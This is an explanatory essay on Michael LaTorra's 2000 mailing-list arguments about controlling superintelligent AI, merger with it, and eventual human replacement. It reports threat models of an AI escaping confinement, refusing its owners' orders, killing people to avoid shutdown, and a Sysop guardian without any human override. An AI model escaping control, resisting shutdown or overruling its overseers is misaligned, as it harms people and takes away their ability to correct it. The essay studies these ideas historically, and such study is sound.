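# Michael LaTorra on the technological singularity and superintelligent AI

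## Who LaTorra was and the debate he joined

Michael LaTorra (1953–2026) was an English teacher, Zen priest and transhumanist. Transhumanists believe that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. From 2000 on, LaTorra took part in their debate about the technological Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the changes that follow. They disagreed over whether people could control a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, and what would happen to humanity if they could not. LaTorra wanted to keep such machines under control until people could merge with them, but he was not sure that anyone could do so.

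He came to the subject from the computer industry, though not from research. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's short biography of him, he spent fifteen years as a technical writer, and according to Metanexus' *LaTorra, Michael*, he did some of his information technology work in Silicon Valley. In 2000 he began teaching technical communication at New Mexico State University. He had already published the book *A Warrior Blends with Life: A Modern Tao* (1993), so his interest in Asian religion was well established before his first known writing on AI.

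LaTorra became a Soto Zen priest in 2004, according to the introduction to the theologian Ted Peters's interview with him, Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 7* (2023). He wrote his earliest known messages on AI in 2000, as a well-read layman. In the main one, from May of that year, he explained anatta, the Buddhist teaching that there is no permanent, indivisible self or soul. Also in 2000, he signed up with the Alcor Life Extension Foundation for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Because he planned to be revived, he had a personal stake in who or what would be in charge in the future.

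His work for transhumanist organisations came mostly after those messages. By December 2002 he and Simon Smith had set up a discussion group for local chapter officers of the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), according to *WTA News December 16, 2002*. He proofread the second half of version 2.0 of the Transhumanist FAQ (now on the site *What is Transhumanism?*), the movement's common statement of its views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most active advocate of the Singularity in LaTorra's circle, commented on the substance of the same version. LaTorra later sat on the boards of the WTA and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He was on the WTA's board in July 2006 when it voted to affiliate with the newly formed Mormon Transhumanist Association, as that group's co-founder Lincoln Cannon recalled in an obituary, *In Memory of Mike LaTorra* (2026). LaTorra died on 2 September 2026.

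### The mailing lists

LaTorra argued about AI on the e-mail list of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists centred in California who had gathered around the philosopher Max More. More's Extropy Institute ran the list. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) traced the group's growth from a magazine, *Extropy*, which printed fifty copies of its first issue in 1988, to the e-mail list, which began in 1991. Goertzel described the Extropian outlook as radical technological optimism combined with libertarian politics. The group defined itself partly by "avoiding religion and dogma", so LaTorra could expect some resistance when he brought Buddhist doctrine into a thread about computing.

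*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which describes a search tool for the old messages, reports about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Yudkowsky. They had discussed the Singularity for two weeks in September 1998, before LaTorra took it up. Some people in the movement were calm about the idea that humanity would be replaced. Goertzel quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, an Extropian hero, who in 1993 told the writer Mark Dery that people were "going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". LaTorra's readers were therefore familiar with the idea that humans could become obsolete, and some did not consider it a misfortune.

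Yudkowsky thought the Extropians talked too much, and in April 1999 he opened a separate list for Singularitarians, people who want the Singularity to happen and work to bring it about safely. In the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), he called the Extropians list the new list's parent and reported a repeated complaint that its members thought too little about practical matters and what to do now.

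SL4 grew out of the same impatience. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, three months before LaTorra's main message on AI. Yudkowsky also ran this list. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", from a scale he had devised for reactions to future technology. In a message of October 2000, he explained that he had meant the scale to measure what a person could accept calmly, not what the person knew about. Someone at level two could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". Members of SL4 were supposed to be no longer astonished by superintelligence and ready to work on it. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, a notice of February 2002, Yudkowsky told newcomers that the list preferred advanced topics to repeating the basics. A message from Arctic Fox in April 2001 gave a fair idea of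 the contents. It recommended SL4 for its recent threads on building a self-improving AI in the open and on how Yudkowsky's institute should handle the press. By 2011 the list had almost no messages.

The third forum, WTA-talk, was the discussion list of the WTA, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce had founded in 1998. Its scope was wider than SL4's and its politics less libertarian than the Extropians'; the FAQ's definition of transhumanism includes both developing enhancement technologies and making them "widely available". The forums' memberships overlapped considerably. Bill Hibbard (2006) sent *Re: Two draft papers*, his reply to Yudkowsky on whether reinforcement learning could produce a safe AI, to SL4, WTA-talk and the Extropians' successor list, ExI chat.

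### The ideas in circulation

Everyone on these lists knew an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good had made in the 1960s. It concerns what people now call recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version is better at making the next improvement. Good took three steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity.
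2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines would in turn be better designers, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Given the definition, the second step is hard to deny. The third holds only if each redesign adds enough ability to make the next one possible, and the next may be harder. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 per cent to the original machine's ability, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 and so on. The total gain never exceeds 20 per cent. If every round instead improves on the previous machine by 10 per cent, ability grows more than tenfold in twenty-five rounds. Good's premises therefore do not support his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the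 last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers kept returning to that condition.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that gave the debate its vocabulary, and added that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He used "Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive progress and "our old models must be discarded". He saw four ways this could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve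 the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Good had thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the hardware of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress might level off before anyone could automate the design work. But he held that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

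Vinge and Drexler disagreed about control. Drexler expected superhuman machines too, but thought people could confine them and examine their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have a year to plan for every half-minute that passed for the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. The comparison assumes that a way out exists, which a designer of confinement would dispute. Others hoped to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favour the rival.

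Vinge viewed the third of his routes more favorably. It was to link people with computers, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought this looked easier than building a mind from scratch, and the best outcome he could imagine was that humans "would become their own successors". But he did not consider it safe. Humans have evolved to be rivals over millions of years, and he thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human. Anyone who proposes merger as the safe course, as LaTorra did, has to answer this objection.

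Uploading, the transfer or copying of a human mind to a computer, was the most ambitious version of that hope. Goertzel listed the transfer of human personalities into more durable and faster "thinking hardware" among the Extropians' aims, and Singularitarians saw it as a cure for death. Uploading assumes that a mind can run on something other than a brain. Vinge reported general agreement on this at a workshop in August 1992, but the workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks", so it probably drew few doubters. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both published well-known arguments against machine minds. Even if a mind could run on a computer, it would still be an open question whether a copy of a person would be that person.

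Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a modest program that could rewrite its own code and so start the process Good had described. It would improve itself to the level "where it can decide what to do next". The proposal, *The Plan to Singularity*, went out to the Extropians and other mailing lists on 1 January 2000. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit through which Yudkowsky pursued the plan, opened on 27 July of that year.

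Yudkowsky (2001) later gave his full treatment of how to make such a machine safe in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length treatise dated 15 June 2001. He defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, including systems far beyond the human level. The definition is about behaviour, and Yudkowsky did not mean that programmers should copy human instincts for friendship into a machine or give it a rulebook. A Friendly AI asked to direct traffic should work out which side of the road leads to fewer accidents and send the cars there, even if no programmer had foreseen the case. Ideally, it would do the right thing even where all its programmers had been wrong about what that was.

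Yudkowsky also held that an acceptable design could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since such methods might work for a while but would then fail completely. He thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. On that assumption, safety depends on the AI's goals, and a plan to control it can at best delay failure.

LaTorra's main message on AI is dated 12 May 2000, thirteen months before *Creating Friendly AI*, so it cannot be a reply to that treatise. The message contains no discussion of goal design, but this does not show that he had considered the idea and rejected it.

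### What survives of his writing

That message, *Consciousness and its vehicles* (LaTorra, 2000), survives in full. It grew out of a thread about cryonics and the death of a fellow Extropian, Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, and LaTorra wrote it in reply to two other members. In it he referred to an earlier post of his, which is known only from a few quoted lines.

Four more of LaTorra's messages date from September 2000, in an exchange headed "Ye Are Gods" about whether people should seek godlike power. His opening message, of 18 September, is preserved in a reply that quotes it, Emlyn (2000), *Re: Ye Are Gods*. His later messages, of 19, 21 and 22 September, survive themselves under the same heading.

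These can be read today because other people saved the Extropians archive from 1996 to 2003. Wei Dai, a former member, put a copy online after noticing that search engines could not index the original. Dai explained this in a comment under *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history of early ideas about AI risk. SL4's archive also survives, but no message by LaTorra has turned up in it. None has turned up from WTA-talk either, although a member of the WTA's board might be expected to have written there.

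LaTorra's later and longer writings are about religion. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Michael LaTorra* lists a paper on religion, spirituality and transhumanism in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* and a 2014 talk, "Where Is Heaven?", which the association recorded. In *Michael LaTorra explains Buddhist Transhumanism in a nutshell*, Prisco (2015) introduced a short text by LaTorra on how he combined Buddhism and transhumanism. LaTorra returned to the subject in a chapter for the collection *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics* (2022) and in the interview with Peters. The main evidence for his views on superhuman AI is still his e-mail from 2000. He wrote it as part of a conversation, and in the May message he asked Yudkowsky to correct his summary of the Singularitarians' views.

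## Control, merger and replacement: his argument about superhuman AI

In his message of 12 May 2000, LaTorra suggested defining the Singularity as "the rise of super-human Artificial Intelligence that inevitably grows". He did not say what would grow (ability, numbers, power) or why it had to. Good had derived the growth from machines that design better machines, but LaTorra named no mechanism of self-improvement. He also did not think the Singularity itself was certain, since he added "if it happens at all" and closed by asking whether it was inevitable. The definition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the message, in which he hoped that people could control AI and described the Singularity as what would follow if they could not. The controlled AI he had in mind must then be one whose growth people can stop or slow, but he did not explain how they would do that.

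LaTorra sorted opinion into three camps. Yudkowsky and the other Singularitarians were in favour, hoping to eliminate poverty, rationalise society and defeat death through uploading. This was a fair account of their hopes. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky linked the end of poverty and hunger to a weak Singularity, in which economic progress merely speeds up enormously, and universal uploading to a far stronger one. He thought a Singularitarian should act in much the same way on either view. But LaTorra left out the danger. Yudkowsky had been telling the list that there was "a significant chance that AIs will indeed wipe us out", a remark that D. den Otter, his regular opponent there, quoted in March 2000. Yudkowsky argued for going ahead because people would have to face this risk eventually, and facing it sooner would leave less time for something else to kill them.

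LaTorra put Vinge in the neutral middle, reasoning that nobody can know what a superior intelligence would think or want. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the version of his essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) did write that the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil". But he also wrote that it could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest, since larger minds might keep humanlike ones as components. Vinge declined to judge the outcome as a whole, but he was not neutral about control, which he considered impractical.

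LaTorra used Drexler to represent the opponents. He specified that they opposed superhuman AI outside human control, rather than what he called "leashed" AI. He also counted the physician John Lilly among them, as a special case he wanted to discuss at length another time.

LaTorra wrote that his own position was "not fixed but varies over projected future time". It comes to this:

1. If people can control AI, they should keep it leashed until they can merge with it, or "cyborgize".
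2. After the merger the AIs would be "us", so they would not compete with humanity.
3. Control may prove impossible, and then the Singularity would unfold by its own logic.
4. In that case the optimists would be right in the near term.
5. Over centuries the pessimists would be right. The AIs would cage humanity and then eliminate it, as superior species do, and as *Homo sapiens* may have done to the Neanderthals.

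There is no contradiction in siding with all these people, because he sided with them under different conditions and at different times.

### Keeping AI on a leash

Two list members objected the next day. Bonnie, who posted as "altamira", asked why the less intelligent should control the more intelligent. She imagined an AI whose makers forbid it to harm any human and require it to pass the same rule on to every AI it designs. The AI would foresee harms that its owner could not, and would refuse orders that led to them. An owner who was convinced that such an order was in his own interest would see the refusal as mutiny or a malfunction. People would then have to either weaken the rule or let the AI overrule them.

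Adrian Tymes pointed out that Bonnie's rule was itself a leash, and described how AIs could lose it without rebelling. Developers leave the rule out of cheap AIs meant for harmless jobs, and gain a little speed. Later someone adapts those AIs to other jobs because that is cheapest, and they outcompete the AIs that still have the rule. Tymes thought it better to give AIs reasons of their own not to kill people. Vinge had already argued that competition favours unrestricted machines, but in Tymes's version nobody decides to take the risk. This is a serious problem for LaTorra, who needs every developer to keep the leash on. LaTorra's next message in the thread, on 15 May, was about consciousness and did not address either objection.

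Drexler still defends a form of control. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity" and proposes that people steer superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that have their own aims. This would answer Bonnie's objection, since there would be no will to restrain, but not Tymes's, because developers would still have a reason to build an autonomous agent if they found it cheaper or faster.

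### Whether merger could come in time

Merger can protect people only if it becomes possible before control fails. The dates in this table are invented and only illustrate how much the outcome depends on the order of events.

| Invented case | Control fails | Merger becomes possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody restrains AI | 2040 | 2050 | Ten years too late |
| Restraint delays AI by fifteen years | 2055 | 2050 | Five years to spare |
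| The same restraint also delays merger by eight years | 2055 | 2058 | Three years too late |

LaTorra hoped that restraint would delay AI without delaying merger. But merging with AI requires capable AI, and research on brain implants may require it too, so broad restraint could delay both. Given these dates, the plan works only if restraint delays the loss of control more than ten years longer than it delays merger.

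Yudkowsky (2000) had argued on the list that AI would come before uploading. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, a message of 12 March, he wrote that someone could realistically create a seed AI with suitable instructions before 2015, but that nobody could upload a thousand people at once by then. Neither had happened by 2015, though his argument depends only on the order, not the date. Den Otter replied that gradual methods, such as neural implants, might need only clever surgeons and "dumb" but powerful computers. If so, people could hold back AI and still develop the surgery.

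The subject came up again in September 2000, in a thread about why an AI would want to be friendly. J. R. Molloy suggested that augmented cyborgs could watch for runaway programs. Eugene Leitl answered that this assumed "a slow, soft Singularity", in which humans and machines converge gradually enough for nearly everyone to keep up. He expected biological parts to slow the cyborgs down and useful implants to arrive too late, while an AI loose on the network would improve in leaps. Samantha Atkins replied that she did not expect human-level AI much sooner than the implants. She wrote that an augmented person could direct several AI agents running at full speed, and that having a slow mind in charge of them was much better than having none.

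Michael Lorrey then defined the terms. In a fast Singularity, the runaway follows within days, weeks or months of the first AI or upload that is smarter than a human. In a slow one, a long period of augmentation comes first, and people add so much to their minds that they may not notice when their original bodies die. Lorrey thought the slow kind more likely. Emlyn thought a slow Singularity contradicted the definition, because exponential growth "doesn't really have a slow option". This is wrong, because a quantity that doubles every twenty years still grows exponentially, and the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence does not imply any particular speed afterwards.

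LaTorra's plan needs Lorrey's slow Singularity, or restraints on AI strong enough to impose one. Despite his doubts, Leitl proposed something similar. He wanted nobody to build AIs with evolutionary algorithms, which breed programs by selection, until uploading was mature. People could then lift the restriction. He did not believe that anyone could give up AI permanently, and he stressed that his scheme only "might" work. Atkins recommended acting as though the Singularity would be slow, since this could give people slightly more control for slightly longer. That is good advice unless it uses up time that people would need if the Singularity were fast, for instance to work on the AI's goals.

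By late 2026 AI systems were in everyday use, but brain implants were still in trials. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reported that US regulators had cleared Musk's company Neuralink to start what the company called the country's first pivotal trial of an implanted brain–computer interface. Until then, Neuralink had worked with just over thirty participants. One of them, who has the paralysing disease ALS, could type using only brain signals. Musk's ambitions go much further. Vance's *The Merge*, a profile of the first recipient, who moves a cursor by thought, reported Musk's belief that humans and machines may become one. Vance had covered the company for eight years but would not predict how fast implants or AI would advance.

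These implants let a paralysed person operate a computer, but they do not make the AI part of the person's thinking, as LaTorra's merger requires. In 1993 Vinge roughly estimated that a link of 100 bits per second would already help stroke patients. Connecting to the optic nerve might give about a million, but only with a detailed map of the visual system and a vast number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a link of that capacity alongside the brain's existing pathways would be much harder, and Vinge suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the device. The evidence as of 2026 indicates that AI has advanced much further than merger. Atkins's looser arrangement, in which a person directs AI agents, does exist, but it gives none of the protection that LaTorra wanted from merger because the agents are not part of the person.

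### Whether a merged mind would keep human interests

LaTorra wanted merger so that the AIs "ARE us rather than competing with us", but people also compete with one another. Yudkowsky had told den Otter in March 1999 that if superintelligences built as AIs turned out hostile, those that began as humans almost certainly would too. Den Otter wanted to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself, and Yudkowsky replied that everyone who reasoned this way would sabotage everyone else. Vinge passed on a reviewer's worry that enhancing individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Merger might protect those who merge and leave the rest facing superior minds with human motives. LaTorra wrote in September 2000 that he wanted to raise everyone to equal status, which would answer the worry if everyone rose at about the same pace.

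Even someone who merges with an AI faces a further problem, because their aims could change. Vinge thought that a mind had to keep growing if it was to live indefinitely, and he asked "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" If the AI did a hundredth of a person's thinking at first and nearly all of it fifty years later, the person might approve of each step and still end up with aims that their original self would have rejected. This need not happen, since someone who leaves all arithmetic to a calculator keeps their own aims. Whether it happens depends on which part of the merged mind sets the goals. LaTorra did not discuss this problem, and it is hard to see how he could avoid the question of how to design an AI's goals, even though merger might have seemed to make that question unnecessary.

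### Benefits first, elimination after centuries

LaTorra expected that if control failed, a good period would be followed by a fatal one, but he gave no reason for the delay. AIs that treat people well at first will harm them later only if the AIs' aims or circumstances change.

Den Otter had argued that an AI's aims would change, and that the longer it existed, the more chances there would be for something to go wrong. Yudkowsky thought the number of chances was limited, and that if an AI did not turn on people within a couple of hours, they need not live in fear for the rest of eternity. Who is right depends on whether the danger falls with time. If the risk starts at a hypothetical 0.5 per cent a year and never falls, the chance of disaster within three centuries is about 78 per cent. If it halves every year, the total chance stays below 1 per cent for ever. LaTorra's long-run pessimism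 therefore depends on the risk persisting. Den Otter expected it to persist because the AI would keep evolving, while Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to learn to avoid even its programmers' mistakes.

Circumstances could change if AIs kept expanding until they needed the land and energy that people live on. To use invented figures again, AIs that started with a thousandth of the Earth's land would have all of it in about 250 years if their share doubled every twenty-five years, and in about ten years if it doubled every year. "Centuries" therefore fits slow growth. LaTorra's definition makes growth inevitable but gives no rate, and some on the list expected growth to be very fast. Leitl, whom Molloy quoted, asked what would happen if a seed AI reached "god status" in five minutes.

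Leitl also expected the danger to come early. He thought an AI only slightly beyond the human level would still have to fear people who might shut it down, and would probably kill everyone to be safe. Atkins replied that an AI able to reprogram itself would soon be out of human reach and have no need to kill anyone. He added that it would lack, for some time, what people know about running a society in the real world. If Leitl is right about the AI's early motive and Atkins is right that it would soon have no need to kill, the danger is greatest at the start and then fades, the reverse of what LaTorra forecast. LaTorra's forecast fits better with AIs that depend on people at first and later stop needing them.

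### The Neanderthal comparison

LaTorra expected elimination because, he argued, superior species eliminate inferior ones. Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of comparison on the same list. When den Otter likened AIs and humans to snakes and rodents in March 2000, Yudkowsky answered that all those animals had evolved and AIs had not. In his 2001 treatise, he gave the full argument that greater intelligence does not by itself create an urge to get rid of rivals. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, he argued, so an evolved creature's goals centre on itself, whereas an AI's goals come from its design and will be selfish only if something in that design makes them so. He gave the example of a punch on the nose. A human hits back by instinct, because hitting back deterred attackers in the ancestral past. A young AI would have no such instinct and might conclude only that it should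 not stand there next time. A more mature AI could work out that retaliation is sometimes useful, but would still use it only where it served the goals it already had.

Den Otter replied that an AI with any goal must survive to achieve it. He argued that survival requires control over one's surroundings, and that other intelligent beings reduce that control. Yudkowsky answered that survival would then be only a means to the goal, and if the goal included giving people opportunities, destroying them would defeat it. The two arguments are compatible. An AI's interest in its own survival threatens people when its goals leave them out. Den Otter also thought that AIs would have to evolve to become superintelligent. If developers bred AIs by selection, as Leitl feared, they could bring back the rivalry that Yudkowsky's argument excludes.

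The history is also less simple than LaTorra's comparison suggests, because Neanderthals and modern humans interbred. In 2010 geneticists published a draft of the Neanderthal genome and found that people with ancestry outside Africa get 1 to 4 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals. Later estimates are close to 2 per cent. LaTorra could not have known this, since the Neanderthal DNA that researchers had studied by 2000 came from mitochondria, which children inherit only from their mothers, and it showed no sign of mixing. Researchers still disagree about how far competition, climate and small numbers each contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance. Even with interbreeding, the precedent is not comforting, because the Neanderthals vanished as a separate population and account for only a small share of their descendants' DNA. If the comparison holds, it also applies to merger, because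 the weaker party may contribute very little to the result.

Yet people could lose their place to AIs that have no drive to compete. In September 2000 Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence would have no motive to exterminate anyone, but he warned that it might see no particular difference between people and other matter and use them for "spare parts". His treatise gives a more ordinary example, an AI traffic controller whose only goal is to keep traffic moving. It might run over pedestrians to raise speeds because it had never occurred to it that this was bad. LaTorra's conclusion could therefore be true even though his reason for it is weak. The idea of caging is harder to defend, since an AI indifferent to people would have no obvious reason to cage them first.

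### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky, the best-known optimist on LaTorra's list, later argued the opposite. In March 1999 he urged people to create a superintelligent AI as fast as possible, and he preferred the risk that it would not be benevolent to the risk of runaway nanotechnology. By September 2000 he was saying that an AI would be friendly because its programmers had made it so. In December 2004 he wrote on SL4 that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

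On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky debated the subject online with three other veterans of the Extropians list: Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He argued that developers cannot inspect the inner workings of large language models and so do not know why the models do what they do. He still holds that an AI need not hate people to kill them, since it may have another use for their atoms, but he is no longer confident that programmers can give it the right goals. He called for a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply.

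Mindplex's reviewer, who sides with the transhumanists, objected that people are black boxes too. They are, but they share an evolved nature that helps them guess what others will do, and Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that AIs do not share it. The other debaters preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to a demand for perfect safety. The old dispute about speed has also continued. In his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, More began a series in 2025 with the essay "Putting Brakes on the Singularity".

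The debate also covered LaTorra's remedy, that if nobody can align powerful AI, it may be safer for people to enhance their own brains or merge with it. Yudkowsky was sceptical. No comment by LaTorra on Yudkowsky's reversal is known. More's main point was that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that advanced AI might prevent these deaths. This counts against LaTorra's wish to hold AI back until merger is possible, since many people would die during the wait. LaTorra had arranged to have himself frozen, so if cryonics works, he stood to lose less by waiting than most people did.

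## Godlike power, consent and Friendly AI

In July 2000, two months after his message on leashed AI, LaTorra answered a question about the "omega-point-deity". An Italian writer named Formenti had called extropianism a "cyber-anarchic-religious movement" that aimed at this deity, and a list member posting as "scerir" asked what it was. LaTorra (2000), in *omega-point-deity*, replied that Formenti was mixed up. The phrase referred to the physicist Frank Tipler, whose book *The Physics of Immortality* argues that life will spread through the universe and gain unlimited computing power as the universe collapses, enough to bring back everyone who ever lived. Tipler identified that end point with God. LaTorra described Tipler as a transhumanist and recommended Anders Sandberg's analysis of the theory, but did not say whether he believed it. The theory requires the universe to collapse eventually,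 but astronomers had reported in 1998 that its expansion was speeding up.

That evening, a member who signed as J. R. suggested that Formenti might have meant the superintelligence that emerges from AI. J. R. mentioned a graph that rose to "10 billion times human intelligence", which might imply an omega-point deity. That figure is finite, unlike Tipler's deity. In September, though, list members argued about a god of J. R.'s kind, one that people might build or become.

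### The "Ye Are Gods" exchange

A member named Mitch speculated that computers descended from human ones might eventually become an "ultimate Mind" that fixed whatever needed fixing in the universe. Emlyn answered that gods were not going to help. Under a heading taken from Psalm 82, LaTorra objected that Mitch was not praying to God but asking for help "in building God to be us".

Emlyn replied the same day that the concept of God was all about "authority, control, dominance". People who decide there is no God may be tempted to make one or become one. Emlyn thought this arrogant and hoped that any attempt to build a guardian superintelligence to protect and oversee humanity would fail. If the aim was instead to raise everyone to equal status, the result would be a society of powerful beings, and calling them gods would add nothing.

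Adrian Tymes pointed out that the Wright brothers and the Apollo engineers may have been arrogant too, and they succeeded. But a faulty guardian could hurt everyone, while a crash at Kitty Hawk would have hurt few people who had not chosen to be there. Tymes made a better point when he distinguished control over resources from control over people, though he admitted he was avoiding the second subject.

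On 19 September LaTorra rejected a ruling elite of guardians with the old question "Who guards the guardians?" He wanted equality, and he called becoming godlike the logical extension of all transhumanism. He pictured a society of gods on Olympus, with the traditional attributes of immortality, omnipotence and omniscience. If he became godlike first, he would offer to help Emlyn do the same, but he would not compel anyone because he believed in free will.

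Two omnipotent beings cannot share a universe if they ever disagree, since at least one of them would not get its way. Emlyn made a different objection the next day, arguing that people might live for thousands of years and move stars, but they would always be limited and could only approach the divine attributes. Being much more powerful than one's ancestors was not enough to make someone a god, or people would already be gods compared with cave dwellers. Emlyn also recalled that the Olympian gods were arrogant and often smote people.

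LaTorra partly conceded on 21 September, writing that the Olympians were not "perfect", only immensely powerful, long-lived and knowledgeable, and that sharing a universe limited them. He still allowed that a god with its own universe could have absolute power, and that someone might one day create such a universe by compressing 20 kilograms of matter until it popped out into a new space-time. As for the smiting, he thought Olympus was much like the existing world, but with more knowledge and, in the tales outside Homer, more compassion toward "lesser beings".

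The distinction answers Emlyn's claim that godhood is impossible, because nobody needs to be perfect to become as powerful as Zeus. But redefining the term does not answer the objection about arrogance and authority. A god is dangerous to its neighbours because it has much more power than they do, and an imperfect god is also more likely to misuse that power. LaTorra's real reply to the charge of domination was his promise of equality and free choice, which would protect everyone only after everyone had gained godlike power. He expected some people to gain it before others, and until the rest caught up, they would depend on the goodwill of those who gained it first.

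### Consent

In the next message, Emlyn wrote that the problem was the goals, not the technologies. In Emlyn's view, people who aim at godhood come to believe they know better than the other six billion. Emlyn had not noticed any step in the plans for a guardian that involved getting broad consensus before "flicking the switch".

LaTorra answered on 22 September that Emlyn defined godhood as authority that a powerful being presumes to take, while he meant the result of technologies that "thrust godly levels of responsibility upon us". Given the dictators of the twentieth century, he understood the fear that someone might build an AI guardian, or become one, without asking anybody. But he saw no way to stop a person who was bright, determined and rich enough. He concluded that if nobody could prevent others from gaining such power and abusing it, "WE must strive to achieve it and use it rightly".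 He added that the Nazis and Communists had not needed God to justify their crimes, and that Emlyn's real fear was therefore of the human capacity for evil. He then asked whether Emlyn agreed with Bill Joy, the computer scientist who wanted to relinquish AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering.

LaTorra's reply was that waiting for consent is futile when a rival will not wait. This does not show that anyone had consented, or that consent was unnecessary. Every other group can reason the same way, which gives each a motive to hurry and to hide its work. The reply also damages his plan of May 2000, which needed every developer to keep AI leashed, because he now said he knew no way to stop a capable builder.

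Emlyn asked "Rightly? How so?" the next day and parodied the argument. In the parody, other people might abuse godly power and we are the good guys, so we must manage everyone's share of it. Emlyn did not side with Joy, and supported developing every technology unless there was a really clear reason not to. Emlyn proposed a cultural remedy in which people would learn humility, rational thinking and self-reliance, so that fewer of them would let a self-important minority make their decisions. That might well reduce the number of people who seek godlike power, but no culture is likely to eliminate them all, and LaTorra had asked about a single capable builder. Emlyn also asked what LaTorra would do with godhood if he had it, but no answer from him is known.

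Samantha Atkins had defended acting without consensus more directly. She wrote that nobody took a poll before accepting that the Earth goes round the Sun, and that 98 per cent of people would never understand the major advances to come. But accepting that the Earth goes round the Sun did nothing to people who disagreed. Nor does knowing more than other people entitle anyone to take risks on their behalf. Surgeons, for example, need a patient's consent even if the patient barely understands the operation.

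### The Sysop

Emlyn was referring to Yudkowsky's guardian, the "Sysop", short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. The Sysop would be a superintelligent Friendly AI that controlled matter much as an operating system controls a computer's memory. People would own their computing material but give it orders through the Sysop's interface, and an order that violated somebody's rights would produce an error message. Yudkowsky expected all the matter in the Solar System to work this way, without anyone noticing until they tried to harm someone who had not consented.

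Yudkowsky wanted the Sysop to prevent wars fought with nanotechnology, and later wars between superhuman minds. In March 2000, he described a thousand people who upload themselves, become superhuman and fight until one is left, so that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of winning. He wrote that a trusted Sysop that divided resources equally might have only a 30 per cent chance of working, but that this was far better than 0.1 per cent. He also argued that nobody could have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass.

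The comparison depends on that last claim. A 0.1 per cent chance of the whole Solar System is worth, on average, one equal share of it, while a 30 per cent chance of one share is worth only 0.3 of a share. Someone who valued resources in proportion to their amount would therefore choose to fight. The Sysop is the better bet for anyone who values the whole Solar System less than 300 times as much as a thousandth of it, which probably includes most people.

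A member posting as "sayke" asked what would happen if he wanted to be the peace treaty himself. Yudkowsky replied, "I don't trust you," explaining that he could not inspect sayke's source code and would probably not trust him even if he could. The same objection applies to the "WE" in LaTorra's answer to Emlyn. LaTorra and Yudkowsky are not known to have discussed the Sysop with each other on SL4, WTA-talk or the Extropians list.

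### How its defenders answered

Den Otter asked how the Extropians would react if a government proposed to put a chip in everyone's head that stopped people from harming one another. He thought they would be furious, and asked why they would accept the same thing from an AI. Yudkowsky answered that such a system is unacceptable in human hands because people evolved to be corruptible and governments have a terrible record. An AI, he said, would be no more likely to become corrupt than a robot would be to start lusting after humans. This addresses the fear of abuse, but people could still object that they had not consented. Den Otter also asked who would monitor the Sysop. Yudkowsky had considered an override for the programmers but decided against it, because he had come to think that planning one would cause enough public anxiety to outweigh the danger of doing without it.

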